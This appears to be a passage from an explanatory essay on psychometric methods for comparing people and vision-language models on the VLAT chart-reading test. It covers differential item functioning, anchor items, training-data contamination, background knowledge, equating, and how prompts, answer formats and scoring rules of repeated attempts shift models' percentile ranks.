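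Invariance requires each item to have the same curve in both groups, so both the slope a and the difficulty b must match. The slope plays roughly the role of the loading, and the difficulty that of the intercept. Meredith imagines a continuous quantity behind each answer, and the answer is right when that quantity passes a threshold. More error in the quantity makes the curve flatter, so error variance is reflected in the slope and has no symbol of its own here. Meredith states that, under standard assumptions, the curves are the same in every group if and only if the continuous quantities meet the requirements of strict invariance.

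Someone who can't read charts at all still gets about a quarter of four-option multiple-choice items right by guessing. A third parameter can raise the bottom of the curve to allow for this, and it also has to match between people and models. If people guess on items that a model omits, the curves for people and the model differ at the low end.

Even if every curve matches, the full set of answers may still be distributed differently. The usual models assume that once θ is fixed, getting one item right doesn't affect the chance of getting another right. But the VLAT has several items about each chart. A model that misread a chart's scale might get all of that chart's items wrong, while people's mistakes might be more scattered. The model's total score would then vary more than a person's, even if both had the same chance of getting each item right.

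### Differential item functioning

An item has *differential item functioning*, or DIF, if people who are equal on the trait but belong to different groups have different chances of getting it right. A group may do worse on an item because it is less able, so worse performance alone does not show DIF. The American names that Kim and Kim removed from the Korean VLAT could have caused DIF.

*Contingency Table Models for Assessing Item Bias* (Mellenbergh, 1982) distinguished uniform from non-uniform bias. In uniform DIF, the same group has the advantage at every level of the trait. Suppose an item has a slope of 1 for everyone, but a difficulty of 0 for people and 1 for models. At θ = 0, a person has a 50 percent chance of answering correctly and a model has a 27 percent chance. At θ = 2, the chances are 88 and 73 percent. The person's odds of a right answer (the chance of being right divided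 by the chance of being wrong) are about 2.7 times the model's at every level.

In *non-uniform* DIF, one group's advantage changes with the level of the trait and may reverse. Suppose an item's difficulty is 0 for everyone, but its slope is 1 for people and 2 for models. At θ = −1, a person has a 27 percent chance of answering correctly and a model has a 12 percent chance. At θ = 1, the chances are 73 percent for the person and 88 percent for the model.

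### The Mantel-Haenszel test

The Mantel-Haenszel test looks for uniform DIF by comparing test takers from two groups who have similar total scores. Here is how it works for an item on a translated test, with invented numbers:

1. Divide the test takers into levels by total score. Two levels are enough for an example, though a real analysis would use many more.
2. At each level, count the right and wrong answers in each group. Say that among low scorers, 40 of 100 people got the item right in the original language and 25 of 100 in translation. Among high scorers, 80 of 100 got it right in the original and 50 of 75 in translation.
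3. Compare the odds. For low scorers they are 40/60 in the original and 25/75 in translation, a ratio of 2. For high scorers they are 80/20 and 50/25, which is also a ratio of 2.
4. Combine the levels into one odds ratio, Σ(AD/T) / Σ(BC/T). At each level, A and B are the numbers of right and wrong answers in the original, C and D are the same numbers in translation, and T is the number of people. The result is 26.4 / 13.2, or 2. A ratio of 1 would mean no uniform DIF.
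5. Check whether chance could explain the result. If the item worked alike in both languages, one would expect about 106.8 right answers in the original-language group, but there are 120. To get the test statistic, subtract a small correction of 0.5 from the difference, square the result and divide by the variance: (13.2 − 0.5)² / 19.3, or about 8.4. Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 only 5 percent of the time, so the item shows DIF.

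The test can miss non-uniform DIF. If one group has the advantage among low scorers and the other among high scorers, the differences can cancel out when the levels are combined.

Another weakness is that the DIF test uses the total score as a substitute for the trait. If many items are biased, the total is biased too, and people with the same total are not equal in ability. Researchers often remove the items that show DIF from the total and rerun the DIF test. But Millsap and Meredith conclude in *Inferential conditions in the statistical detection of measurement bias* (1992) that methods based only on observed scores can't, in general, show whether a test is biased.

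### The likelihood-ratio test

The likelihood-ratio test estimates the trait instead of using the total score. It needs some *anchor items*, which researchers assume to work alike in both groups. The steps are:

1. Fit logistic curves to both groups' answers at once. Give each anchor item the same a and b in both groups, and do the same for the item under study. The groups can still differ in their average θ.
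2. Record the log-likelihood, a number that is higher when the fitted curves make the observed answers more probable. Say it is −10,412.3.
3. Fit the curves again, this time letting the item under study have a different a and b in each group. The log-likelihood rises to, say, −10,406.1.
4. Double the difference, which gives 12.4. If the item had no DIF, this number would exceed 5.99 only about 5 percent of the time in large samples, so the item shows DIF.
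5. To find out which kind, fit the curves once more with only b allowed to differ. If this gives nearly all of the improvement, the DIF is uniform. If a has to differ too, it is non-uniform.

With a large enough sample, this test, like the chi-squared test in the TIMSS example, can detect differences too small to matter. The estimates of a and b show how much the chances differ, so they are as important as the test result.

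### A 50-item example

An invented example shows how much DIF can affect a percentile. A person and a model both have θ = 0 and take a test of 50 items, all with a slope of 1. For people, every item has a difficulty of 0. For the model, 25 items have a difficulty of 2, perhaps because they require telling apart similar colors, and the rest have a difficulty of 0.

The person has a 50 percent chance on every item and an expected score of 25. The model has a 50 percent chance on 25 items and a 12 percent chance on the other 25, so its expected score is 12.5 + 3.0, or 15.5. Suppose people's scores have a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 8, as they would if θ had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 0.63 among them. The model's standard score is then (15.5 − 25) / 8, or −1.19. That puts it at the 12th percentile, even though by assumption it has exactly as much of the trait as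 the average person.

Now suppose the 25 items that were equally hard for both become easier for the model, with a difficulty of −2. The model has an 88 percent chance of answering each one correctly, so its expected total is 22 + 3, or 25. This puts it back at the 50th percentile, its correct rank, although none of the 50 items has the same difficulty for the model as for people.

But the rank is correct only because the two kinds of DIF happen to cancel out at θ = 0. At θ = 1, the person's expected score is 36.6, at the 93rd percentile, while the model's is only 30.5, at the 76th. The model's chance of a correct answer has risen from 12 to 27 percent on the items that are hard for it, but could rise only from 88 to 95 percent on the easy ones.

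A different selection of items would also upset the balance. If someone shortened the test to 25 items, keeping 15 that are hard for the model and 10 that are easy for it, the model at θ = 0 would have an expected score of 10.6, compared with 12.5 for the average person. That would put the model at about the 33rd percentile.

### Partial invariance and the choice of anchor items

Under *partial invariance*, some items work the same way in both groups and others don't, which can be enough for a fair comparison. Reise, Widaman and Pugh (1993) studied whether mood ratings from Minnesota and China were comparable. Their paper, *Confirmatory Factor Analysis and Item Response Theory*, describes full or partial invariance as part of establishing a common scale.

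The items that work the same way in both groups serve as anchors. Researchers give these items the same parameters in both groups, let the other items' parameters differ, and then estimate everyone's θ on one scale. In the first version of the 50-item example, the right anchors are the 25 items with a difficulty of 0 for both people and the model. The model gets half of these right, as an average person does, so its estimated θ is 0. The other 25 items get an estimated difficulty of 2 for the model, so they no longer lower its estimated ability.

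It is hard to know which items to use as anchors. Suppose a researcher picks the other 25 items and so assumes they have a difficulty of 0 for the model too. The model gets 12 percent of them right, so its estimated θ is −2. It gets half of the remaining items right, so those appear to have a difficulty of −2 for the model and look unfairly easy.

| Items used as anchors | Model's estimated θ | Difficulty of items 1–25 for the model | Difficulty of items 26–50 for the model |
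|---|---|---|---|
| 1–25 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 26–50 | −2 | −2 | 0 |

Both rows give the same chance of a right answer on every item, because with a slope of 1 the chance depends only on θ − b. The model's answers therefore can't show which row is correct, however many there are. But the model ranks as an average reader of charts under the first row and below practically everyone under the second.

In the second version of the example, half the items have a difficulty of 2 for the model and half have −2, so none of them are right as anchors. Using the hard items as anchors gives an estimated θ of −2, and using the easy ones gives +2. The true value is 0, but we couldn't learn that from any choice of items within the test. Item bias is always relative to other items that someone assumes are fair. If no items are fair, the groups share no scale, and the test can't place a member of one group within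 the other.

Researchers tend to trust the majority of the items. *Identifying Item Bias* describes a test whose items form two streams when plotted for boys and girls. The larger stream contains items favoring either sex, and the smaller one favors girls. The paper suggests keeping most of the larger stream as an unbiased measure of a "new" variable defined by those items. This is reasonable if most items are fair, but if most have the same flaw, the method keeps the flawed items and rejects the fair ones.

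### A translated entrance exam

Applicants to Israel's universities take the Psychometric Entrance Test, which the National Institute for Testing and Evaluation writes in Hebrew and adapts into several other languages. *Identifying the Causes of DIF in Translated Verbal Items* (Allalouf, Hambleton and Sireci, 1999) compared the Hebrew and Russian versions of verbal items and found differential item functioning (DIF) in 34 percent of them, including 45 percent of the sentence completions and 65 percent of the analogies. Most of the analogies with DIF favored the Russian speakers. The main causes were changes in word difficulty, item format and content, and differences in cultural relevance.

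In cApStAn's *Translatability of test items and challenges in scoring and equating adapted tests* (2020), the researcher Avi Allalouf explains why translating analogies causes so much trouble. An analogy item may contain only ten words, so one word that is more familiar in the new language can make the item much easier. Reading passages translate better because each word matters less, and translation usually has little effect on mathematics questions.

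One response was to rewrite the items. Allalouf (2018), in *Retaining Translated Verbal Reasoning Items by Revising DIF Items*, reports that a panel of translators and researchers revised 37 of them and gave them to new test takers. DIF decreased in 27 items, significantly in 12, but increased in eight, even though the panel had a list of likely causes to work from.

The institute also uses DIF analysis to choose the anchor items that link each translated version to the Hebrew scale. Allalouf recommends leaving items with DIF out of the anchor set, but warns that removing too many makes the set too short for reliable linking. He also says subject experts should check whether the difference is relevant to what the test measures before the institute drops items from scoring. In rare cases, one language group knows more about something the test is supposed to cover.

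Rapp and Allalouf (2002), in *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Equating*, checked how well this linking works for two of the languages. Each verbal section has 30 items. On average, about 13 of them served as anchors in one language and 18 in the other. Rapp and Allalouf linked the translated sections to the Hebrew ones by two routes, which should have given nearly the same result. On average, the results differed by 1 to 2 points in the language with fewer anchors and by 0.5 to 1 point in the other. The institute's usual estimate of the standard error would have been only 0.1 to 0.2 points. Some of the discrepancy may have arisen because people perform differently on earlier and later sections, so the linking may be more stable than these figures suggest.

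The linking also depends on the anchor items keeping their meaning and difficulty in translation, which Rapp and Allalouf call an "untestable assumption". DIF analysis can find an item that became harder relative to the others when it was translated. But if translation made every item harder by the same amount, the analysis would flag none of them, and the people who took that version would appear less able.

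## Answers from memory and background knowledge

A vision-language model can get a VLAT item right without reading the chart. The model's training data may have included the item and its answer, a problem called *contamination*. The VLAT appeared in 2017, long before companies trained the models now tested on it. The training data may also have included the fact that a chart shows. For example, the answer to one item is the price of a barrel of oil in February 2015, which appears in many news reports. A model can also use a rough estimate of oil prices to rule out implausible options and guess among the rest.

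If a researcher redraws the chart and rewords the question, a memorized answer becomes less useful, but a model can still answer from background knowledge, such as the price of oil. If the researcher also changes the data, both memorized answers and background knowledge lead to wrong answers. Ruling out implausible options can still help in either case.

Each of these shortcuts makes the score depend on a second trait in addition to chart-reading ability. Suppose a person and a model both have a 50 percent chance of reading any given chart correctly. The person already knows the answer to 10 percent of the items and the model to 60 percent, and both answer from knowledge when they can. The person's chance of a right answer is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5, or 55 percent. The model's is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 80 percent. If the data are then changed so that everything they know is wrong, the person falls to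 45 percent and the model to 20 percent. They read charts equally well throughout, but the model scores 25 percentage points higher than the person on the original items and 25 points lower on the altered ones.

Background knowledge would not violate measurement invariance if people and models with the same chart-reading ability also had the same amount of background knowledge and relied on it equally often, because their item response functions would still match.

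### The rebuilt VLAT

For *Do LLMs Have Visualization Literacy?*, Hong, Seto and colleagues (2025) first planned to use the original VLAT items. In a pilot, GPT-4 kept giving the VLAT's own answers to some of them, so the researchers suspected contamination and rebuilt the whole test. Their suspicion was reasonable, but the matching answers were weak evidence, because a model that read the charts correctly would also give them.

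The researchers redrew all 12 charts in the original style with random values, adjusting them by hand where an item needed a trend. They revised the questions and options so that every right answer differed from the original one, removed printed values from the charts, and did not publish the new answers during the study. GPT-4 and Google's Gemini then answered each of the 53 items 120 times, with the options in varying order. The models had to reply with a single letter and could not skip an item.

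Both models are from around the start of 2024, so their scores are out of date. The published item results average about 38 percent correct for each model. Random guessing would give 33 percent, and people in the VLAT's tryout got about 66 percent. Under the VLAT's scoring rule, both models would have a corrected score of about 4. Bendeck and Stasko reported a score of 19.67 for GPT-4 on the original items, which is at the 13th percentile of the old norms. A score of 4 would be below more than 99 percent of people. The two studies differed in other ways, including the ban on skipping questions, so the new data may not explain the whole gap.

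The difference is largest on the 12 items that ask for a highest or lowest value. GPT-4 got eight of them right on the original charts. On the rebuilt charts, it was right 22 percent of the time overall and less than 10 percent of the time on eight of the 12 items. A model that couldn't read the charts would get about 25 percent right by guessing. Something must have led GPT-4 to choose particular wrong options, and Hong and colleagues suggest that it was prior knowledge of the VLAT or the real data.

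Two experiments give more direct evidence that the models answered from background knowledge. In the first, the researchers removed the answer options and asked for Indiana's unemployment rate, which was 1.1 to 2.3 percent on the rebuilt map. GPT-4 and Gemini gave one right answer in 480 attempts, half of them with the map and half without, and their wrong answers were close to the real rate. In the second, the researchers replaced names with labels such as "City N" and "Party A" on 40 of the items. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 31 to 42 percent, and Gemini's from 39 to 43 percent. GPT-4 improved most on the chart of approval ratings for political parties, from 4 to 37 percent. The data hadn't changed, so the real names had probably misled it.

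Their comparison of answers with and without charts is less convincing. They sorted the items into 49 combinations of chart type and task, and adding the chart significantly helped GPT-4 on only 18 of these and Gemini on 20. They concluded that the models answered mostly from background knowledge. But a model that can't read a chart would also gain nothing from seeing it, regardless of its background knowledge. The researchers also used different, text-only versions of the models for the questions without charts.

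Prior knowledge can't explain every failure either. The histogram of taxi ratings showed random data that didn't describe a real company. When asked for the most common rating, GPT-4 chose the right option only 6 percent of the time, but when it was given no options, it answered with a number in the right range in all 120 attempts. It could evidently read the histogram but had trouble matching its reading to an option.

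GPT-4's results on the original test also make it unlikely that it had memorized the whole answer key. It answered only three of the 13 value-retrieval items correctly and omitted six. Memorizing the key would have made these items as easy as any others.

### Testing for contamination

One way to detect contamination is to compare a model's results on original and altered items. *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbation* (2025) deliberately trained open models on test items and then altered the items. A model that has only memorized an image and its answer should fail on the altered version, even if that version is no harder. The method therefore depends on knowing how hard the altered items are.

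Das, Tarun and Mueller (2025), in *Charts-of-Thought*, gave three models both the original VLAT and a version they had rebuilt. They suspected that GPT-4.5 had memorized nine original items, because it answered them in the exact wording of the published answers and showed no reasoning. But the prompt included the answer options, so even a model that had not been exposed to the VLAT before could have copied that wording.

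The total scores give little sign of memorization. With a prompt that made the models extract the data step by step, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a corrected score of 50.17 on the original items and 49.44 on the rebuilt ones. GPT-4.5 scored 34.33 and 35.67, and Gemini 2.0 Pro scored 33.50 and 42.78. Models that relied heavily on memorized answers should have done clearly better on the originals. But nobody gave the rebuilt version to people, so its difficulty is unknown. It may have been easier, which would hide some of the benefit of memorization.

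### Charts that contradict the facts

When a model gives a wrong answer on a chart with random data, it may have misread the chart, or read it correctly but answered from prior knowledge. *Disentangling Visual and Factual Correctness in LVLMs' Visualization Literacy*, by Soohyun Lee, Jaeyoung Kim and colleagues, describes a test designed to separate these cases. In one example, a bubble chart of the planets swaps the sizes of Mars and Jupiter. A model that answers that Jupiter is larger is factually correct but contradicts the chart.

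The test has 48 items on well-known subjects such as economics and nature, with charts that contradict the facts. Each item offers one answer that matches the chart, one that matches the real world, an option to omit and usually some other wrong answers. The researchers dropped two of the VLAT's tasks, finding anomalies and finding clusters, because these depend on spotting patterns and not on facts. They gave the test to 15 models available in spring 2026, with 120 orderings of the options for each item. They also ran two control conditions:

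1. The same charts with neutral placeholders instead of real names, to measure how well a model reads charts when it has no facts to recall.
2. The same questions with no chart, to measure how many of the facts a model knows.

Thirty people in the United States took the main test without being told that the charts were false. These are the results for them and six of the models, in percent:

| Test taker | Chose the chart's answer | Chose the real-world answer | Chose the chart's answer, names removed | Chose the real-world answer, no chart |
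|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 61 | 13 | not tested | not tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91 | 6 | 94 | 89 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 79 | 14 | 92 | 83 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64 | 31 | 88 | 85 |
| GPT-5.5 | 49 | 38 | 75 | 85 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 38 | 51 | 73 | 63 |
| Grok 4.20 | 17 | 58 | 36 | 58 |

Qwen3-VL-32B, an open model from Alibaba, chose the chart's answer almost twice as often when the names were removed. A test with false data would therefore greatly underestimate how well it reads charts. On a chart with true data, answering from memory would raise its score. The last column shows how large that benefit could be. With no chart, the 15 models got between 58 and 89 percent of the questions right. The benefit is probably smaller on the VLAT, because the researchers chose especially well-known facts for their test. One VLAT chart, for example, shows the price of peanuts from room service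 in Las Vegas, which few people or models would know.

Soohyun Lee and colleagues combine the four percentages into an index. For each item, they correct the percentages for guessing and then calculate

index = (v − f) / (v + f).

Here v is how often the model chooses the chart's answer, divided by how often it does so with the names removed, and f is how often it chooses the real-world answer, divided by how often it does so with no chart. If a model chooses the chart's answer 60 percent of the time with names and 80 percent without, v is 0.75. If it chooses the real-world answer 20 percent of the time with the chart and 80 percent without, f is 0.25, and the index is 0.5. An index of 1 means the model always follows the chart, and −1 means it always follows the facts. The models' averages ranged from −0.59 for Grok 4.20 to +0.89 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and nine of the 15 were above zero.

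The researchers also told the models to treat the chart as true, which moved Qwen3-VL-32B from −0.50 to +0.60 but had no clear effect on GPT-5.5. On a true-false item about whether IBM's revenue was larger than Facebook's, the instruction reduced GPT-5.5's rate of following the chart from 97 to 29 percent. Telling a model to rely on the chart therefore doesn't guarantee that it will. The researchers had turned the models' extended reasoning off or down to its lowest setting, and the same models might follow charts more closely when they reason at length.

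### People's background knowledge

People use background knowledge too, and test developers have long tried to limit it. In *Visualization Literacy*, Boy, Rensink, Bertini and Fekete (2014) describe chart-reading tests that use a scenario to keep participants from relying on what they know about the data. In the Mini-VLAT study by Öney and colleagues, one expert said the time for the map question was too short "unless I have a good grasp of geography". The question requires knowing where the American states are, which is part of reading the map but gives Americans an advantage.

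Background knowledge wouldn't distort a comparison between people and models if both relied on it to the same degree, but the results on the false charts suggest that most models rely on it more. All 30 people had a positive index, although theirs, unlike the models', isn't adjusted for the two control conditions. People chose the real-world answer 13 percent of the time, while 13 of the 15 models did so at least 30 percent of the time. Of the other two models, Claude Opus 4.7 chose it 14 percent of the time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose it less often than people did. Invariance might therefore hold in this respect for some models but not others.

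But people may have followed the charts because they didn't know the facts, rather than because they ignored what they knew. Nobody gave them the questions without charts, so it's unclear which. Either would have a similar effect on a comparison using the original VLAT, since in both cases people have to get the answer from the chart. The best evidence would still come from giving people the VLAT's questions without the charts and comparing the percentage they got right with a model's. This would show how much each could gain from knowledge and plausible guessing.

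### Old norms and fresh items

The original VLAT has the norms needed for a percentile, but models may know its items or the facts in its charts. New items avoid this contamination, but no norm group has taken them. So far, researchers have mostly compared models' scores on new items with people's scores on the original ones, as Hong and colleagues and Das and colleagues did. Seto, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) did the same in *LLMs have Visualization Literacy*, using another new set of 53 items that they wrote, and found that newer models beat people on most of them.

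This comparison is valid only if the original and rebuilt items are equally hard for people. Das and colleagues describe the two versions as having "identical analytical complexity", but Gemini 2.0 Pro's score of 33.50 on the original items would be at the 72nd percentile of the old norms, and its score of 42.78 on the rebuilt items would be at the 96th. Unless the rebuilt items were unusually easy for Gemini, at least one of these ranks is misleading.

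Changing an item's answer can also change its difficulty. One true-false item asks whether a metro system's ridership generally increases with its number of stations. Only 26 percent of people answered correctly on the original chart, well below the 50 percent expected from guessing. Hong and colleagues changed every answer, and on their version GPT-4 was right 93 percent of the time and Gemini every time. These results would make sense if people and models all tended to choose "true", the plausible answer, whatever the chart showed. The models would then have beaten people only because the right answer had changed. GPT-4 beat people on 14 items, eight of which were true-false.

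### Equating two forms of a test

*Equating* puts two forms of a test on one scale. The simplest way is to give both forms to the same people, half of them taking the old form first. Suppose they average 28.82 on the old form, with a standard deviation of 8.16, and 24 on the fresh form, with a standard deviation of 9. A score x on the fresh form then corresponds to

y = 28.82 + (8.16 / 9) × (x − 24)

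on the old one. A score of 33 on the fresh form becomes 36.98, which is at the 84th percentile of the old norms. Without equating, a score of 33 would be at the 70th.

The precision of the converted score depends on how many people take both forms and how well the forms agree. If 200 people take both and their scores correlate at 0.75, the standard error near the average is 8.16 × √(2 × 0.25 / 200), or about 0.4 points, which is about 2 percentile points. With 30 people, the standard error would be about 5 percentile points.

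In another method, two groups take different forms that share some common items, called anchors. Their results on the anchors show whether one group is more able, and any remaining difference in average scores reflects the difficulty of the forms. For a fresh VLAT, the anchors would be old VLAT items. A model may have memorized these, so only people should take them, and the model should take only the fresh items.

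A high correlation or similar averages are not enough to justify using one test's percentile norms for another. Pandey and Ottley found a correlation of 0.75 between the Mini-VLAT and the VLAT, but it would be the same if one of the tests were much harder. Soohyun Lee and colleagues compared people's corrected scores on the false charts with those of the VLAT's original participants, and the averages were 53.7 and 51.9 percent of the available points. They showed statistically that the true difference was less than 10 percentage points. This is good evidence that the new test isn't drastically harder, but a difference of 10 points would move an average person from the 50th percentile to the 27th or the 73rd.

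For the old percentiles to apply to a new version of the VLAT, its developers would need to keep the same mix of charts and tasks and reach about the same reliability. They would also need to use one of the two equating designs, with people similar to the original norm group taking the new version under the original time limit and scoring rule. But once they had recruited a few hundred people, it might be simpler to replace the old norms with new ones based on those people's scores.

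Neither option makes models and people rely equally on outside knowledge. Equating only describes how people's scores on the two forms correspond, so a model that answers from remembered facts instead of the chart would still rank too low on a fresh form with false data. Charts about invented places and products would help, because there would be no facts to recall. Their developers would also have to keep them private, since a published set could end up in later models' training data.

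## Instructions, answer formats and repeated attempts

A norm describes how a group of people scored under particular *test conditions*: the instructions, time limit, answer format, number of attempts and scoring. If the conditions change, people of the same ability may get different scores, and the old distribution no longer shows how a new score ranks. This is why examiners read out the same instructions in every room and stop everyone at the same time.

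The definition of measurement invariance covers this too, with the conditions c in place of the group. Norms carry over to new conditions if

f(X | θ, c) = f(X | θ).

When a model takes the VLAT, the test-taker and the testing conditions usually both differ from those behind the human norms, so we can't tell from the score alone how much each difference mattered.

Test conditions seem to matter a good deal even among people. Pandey and Ottley's timed participants averaged 35 out of 53, a score that would be at about the 29th percentile among the untimed people Brockbank and colleagues tested, though differences between the two groups may explain part of the gap. The experts Öney and colleagues interviewed said the time limit, ambiguous questions and missing steps in the procedure affected their performance.

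### Conditions for people and for models

These are the main conditions in two studies of people and three of models:

| | Original norms | Brockbank and colleagues | Bendeck and Stasko | Das and colleagues | Seto and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test takers | People | People | GPT-4 | Three models from early 2025 | Three models from late 2025 |
| Time limit | 25 seconds per item | None | None | None | None |
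| If unsure | Skip | May skip | Reply "Omit" | Choose the best answer | Guess |
| Penalty for wrong answers | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sitting | All items together | All items together | Each item separately | Each item separately | Each item separately |
| Attempts per item | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 with each prompt | 120 |

A cap on how much text a model can write before it answers is the closest equivalent to a time limit. Without a cap, a model can work through a question at length, which people can't do in 25 seconds.

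The advice on guessing matters most when wrong answers carry no penalty. A person who skips four items with four options each will get, on average, one fewer right answer than someone who guesses. This lowers their score by 1.9 percentage points, or about 5 percentile points near the middle of Brockbank and colleagues' distribution. The current version of the Mini-VLAT has this problem even among people. Pandey and Ottley tell people to skip a question if they are unsure but don't penalize wrong answers, so anyone who follows the advice will tend to score lower than an equally able person who ignores it.

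People also see several items about the same chart in a row. They can use what they learned about its layout on the first item to answer the next, but they may get tired. A model that gets each item in a separate session has neither the benefit nor the fatigue, and it's hard to say whether this favors people or the model.

The order of the options can matter too, because a model may tend to choose a certain letter regardless of the question. Seto and colleagues used each of the 24 possible orders of four options five times, and both orders of a true-false item 60 times. A model that always chose (a) would get exactly a quarter of the four-option trials right. With a single fixed order, its score would depend on how often (a) was the right answer.

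Models commonly shrink large images before processing them, which can blur thin gridlines and small labels, so two researchers who send the same chart at different sizes may not be giving the same test. Tools can also change the task, because a model that can run programs could measure a bar in pixels instead of judging its height.

Access to the data behind a chart makes an even larger difference. In a separate experiment, recounted by Das and colleagues, Bendeck and Stasko tested GPT-4 on an existing set of 629 questions about bar and line charts. It answered 31 percent correctly from the images alone and 87 percent when it also had the data.

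### Scoring repeated attempts

When a model answers the same item several times, the evaluator has to decide how to combine the answers. Suppose a model has a 70 percent chance of getting each item right on any attempt, and its attempts are independent. With three attempts per item, four reasonable-sounding rules give very different results. The percentiles here assume a normal distribution with Brockbank and colleagues' mean of 74.6 percent and standard deviation of 15.1 points.

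| An item counts as right if | Expected score | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the three attempts (no single verdict) | 70.0% | 38th |
| At least two attempts are right | 78.4% | 60th |
| At least one attempt is right | 97.3% | 93rd |
| All three attempts are right | 34.3% | Below the 1st |

Real models tend to repeat their answers, so the differences are usually much smaller. GPT-4 got 28 items right under Bendeck and Stasko's rule, which counted an item as right only if all three answers were right. Das and colleagues give 29.33 for the same results, presumably the average of the three runs.

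Averaging the attempts is the best rule for comparing a model with people, because people had one attempt and the average estimates how the model would do with one. Das and colleagues write that they required three right answers out of three, but they report scores such as 50.33 out of 53, which are only possible if they averaged the runs.

Many repetitions make the average more precise, but they can limit which models a researcher can test. Seto and colleagues needed 6,360 answers per model for their main experiment. Google allowed only 250 requests a day to Gemini 3 Pro, so the experiment would have taken nearly a month. The researchers tested the smaller Gemini 3 Flash instead.

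### One example in the prompt

Seto and colleagues published their results in June 2026. They drew new VLAT-style charts, wrote 53 new items for them, and kept the answers private during the study. They reused Hong and colleagues' prompt, telling the models to reply with only the letter of the best option, "or make a random guess if unsure".

They then repeated the test with one example in the prompt, consisting of a chart, a question and its answer. In a third version, the example also included the steps of the solution. The examples came from either the original VLAT or Hong and colleagues' version, and each model answered every item 24 times with each source. These are the percentages of right answers, with the corresponding percentile among Brockbank and colleagues' participants in brackets:

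| Model | No example | Example with answer | Example with solution steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 79.94 (64th) | 57.27 (13th) | 56.76 (12th) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 91.1 (86th) | 93.55 (90th) | 93.59 (90th) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93.68 (90th) | 95.20 (91st) | 91.90 (87th) |

The percentiles are only an illustration, since the people answered the original items and could skip them. But they show how much a model's ranking against people can depend on the prompt. The same example slightly helped Gemini but moved Claude from above the human average to far below it.

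Claude almost certainly didn't become that much worse at reading charts. Seto and colleagues noticed that it often explained its choice by discussing every option, mentioning all of the letters instead of replying with just one. Their scoring script marked such replies wrong even when Claude had reached the right answer. Both of Claude's main scores may therefore be too low, and the drop between them may come partly or mostly from the scoring. On two items, Claude's score fell from 100% without an example to 0% with one. If Claude had only lost the ability to read those charts, it would still have scored about 25% by guessing.

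The researchers knew that a stricter answer format would have avoided the problem, but kept the old prompt so that they could compare their results with Hong and colleagues'. This helps the comparison between generations of models, but it means that Claude's score reflects both chart reading and following a formatting instruction. Someone could separate the two by grading the answers Claude reached in the saved replies, regardless of format.

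### Charts-of-Thought

Das and colleagues changed the instructions much more. Their prompt, which they call Charts-of-Thought, has four tasks for a model to complete before it answers:

1. List all the numbers on the axes, then put every data point in a table.
2. Sort the table from the highest value to the lowest.
3. Check each value against the chart and correct any mistakes.
4. Answer the question from the corrected table, comparing each value individually.

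This can help because everything a language model has written becomes input for the rest of its reply. Once the table is in the reply, the model can compare written numbers instead of judging bars or lines again. The correct answer to one item, the number of months in which coffee beans were cheaper than in December 2014, is 12. With an ordinary prompt, GPT-4.5 answered 5, and Gemini 2.0 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered 9. With Charts-of-Thought, Gemini and Claude answered correctly, and GPT-4.5 answered 11, which wasn't one of the options.

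The ordinary prompt told the models to choose the best answer using the chart and not outside knowledge. Das and colleagues compared the two prompts on their rebuilt version of the VLAT. These are the corrected scores, with the percentile under the original norms in brackets:

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Charts-of-Thought |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 23.50 (26th) | 35.67 (80th) |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 37.72 (86th) | 42.78 (96th) |
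| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 39.89 (91st) | 49.44 (99th) |

The study's best-known result is Claude's score of 50.17 on the original VLAT, compared with the human mean of 28.82. Das and colleagues used only the Charts-of-Thought prompt on that test, so nobody knows how much of the score came from the prompt. On the rebuilt items, Claude and Gemini both scored well above the human average without the prompt. GPT-4.5 is the only one of the three models for which scoring above or below the human average depends on the prompt.

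The time limit also affects these ranks. With the ordinary prompt, Claude got 44.33 items right, or 83.6 percent. Among the untimed people in Brockbank and colleagues' study, that score would be at the 73rd percentile instead of the 91st. Some of the difference comes from the scoring and from who was tested, but a model with no time limit should at least be compared with people who had none.

GPT-4.5 and Gemini did worse on the treemap with the new prompt, and Claude got half of the bar chart items wrong with either prompt. While developing the new prompt, Das and colleagues found that accuracy fell by 18 percent without the instruction to make a table and by 7 percent when they reordered the tasks. They don't say which questions they tested this on. If they used the rebuilt VLAT, they partly fitted the prompt to the test, and the gains on other charts could be smaller. The fourth task, which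 has the model mark all values "even slightly below the reference", looks tailored to items like the one about coffee.

This prompt may be a fair way to bring out what a model can do, or it may make the VLAT a different test. Das and colleagues argue that the steps follow the way people naturally read charts, by extracting values and then comparing them. If so, the prompt only gets a model to do what a person would do without being asked. But the people in the norm group had to think of a method themselves, and nobody could copy out and check all the data in a chart within 25 seconds.

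### Which changes are acceptable

Examiners face a similar problem when candidates with disabilities ask for different conditions. Testing specialists call a change an *accommodation* if the test still measures the same construct, and a *modification* if it doesn't. Reading the questions aloud is an accommodation on a mathematics test, because a candidate with dyslexia still has to do all the mathematics. It would be a modification on a reading test, because the examiner would be doing some of the reading.

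Extra time is a more difficult case. If a test is not meant to measure speed, giving a slow reader more time removes an irrelevant obstacle. But candidates without a disability often gain from extra time too, which implies that the time limit was also holding them back. A score with extra time would then be too high to compare fairly with norms from people who had to hurry. Specialists therefore check whether an accommodation helps the people who need it much more than it helps everyone else.

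The same reasoning gives a rule for models. Existing norms still apply after a change of conditions if both of these are true:

- The model still has to do everything the test is meant to measure.
- People's scores would stay about the same if they got the same change.

Some changes to the test let a model answer without reading the chart, such as giving GPT-4 the data behind the charts. The score then doesn't measure chart reading, and new norms can't fix that. Other changes still require the model to read the chart but would help people too, such as an instruction to guess on a test with no penalty for wrong answers. The score can then still measure chart reading, but it needs norms from people who took the test under the new conditions.

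If Seto and colleagues accepted any reply that clearly stated the right option, rather than only a letter, Claude Opus 4.5 would still have to read the chart and choose an answer. People's scores wouldn't change, because they mark their choice directly. The more lenient scoring is therefore an accommodation. It makes the comparison with people fairer, as long as the grader gives no credit to a reply without a final answer.

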